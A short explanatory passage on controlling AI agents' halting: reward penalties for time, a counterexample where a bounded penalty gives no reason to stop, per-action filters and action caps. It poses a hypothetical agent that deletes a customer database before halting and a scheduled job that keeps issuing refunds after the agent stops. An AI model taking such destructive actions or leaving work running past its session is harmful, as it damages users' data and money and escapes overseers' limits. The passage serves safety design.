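They also suggest giving the AI a reason to halt by subtracting a penalty for time from its reward. The penalty must keep growing and eventually exceed any possible reward, but these two conditions don't ensure that the agent has a reason to stop. If finishing is worth 1 and the total penalty after t steps is 2 − 1/t, the penalty exceeds 1 from the second step on and keeps growing. Yet after ten steps it can grow by at most another 0.1, so an agent with a steady chance of finishing at each step can expect to gain by continuing. Their exponential penalty avoids this because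 each further step eventually adds more to the penalty than finishing could add to the reward. Both penalties work only through the agent's own choices, so neither can replace an outer limit.

Melo and colleagues state that halting does not guarantee alignment. An agent can delete a customer database on turn 3 and halt on turn 4 without reaching its turn cap. A filter that checks only the final answer would run too late to prevent the deletion, so a filter needs to check every action before the agent takes it.

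A cap on actions can limit harm that adds up. If an agent can issue refunds of at most $20 each and the cap allows 50 actions, it can give away at most $1,000 per run. The cap does not protect in this way against a single irreversible action, or against a scheduled job that keeps issuing refunds after the agent has halted.
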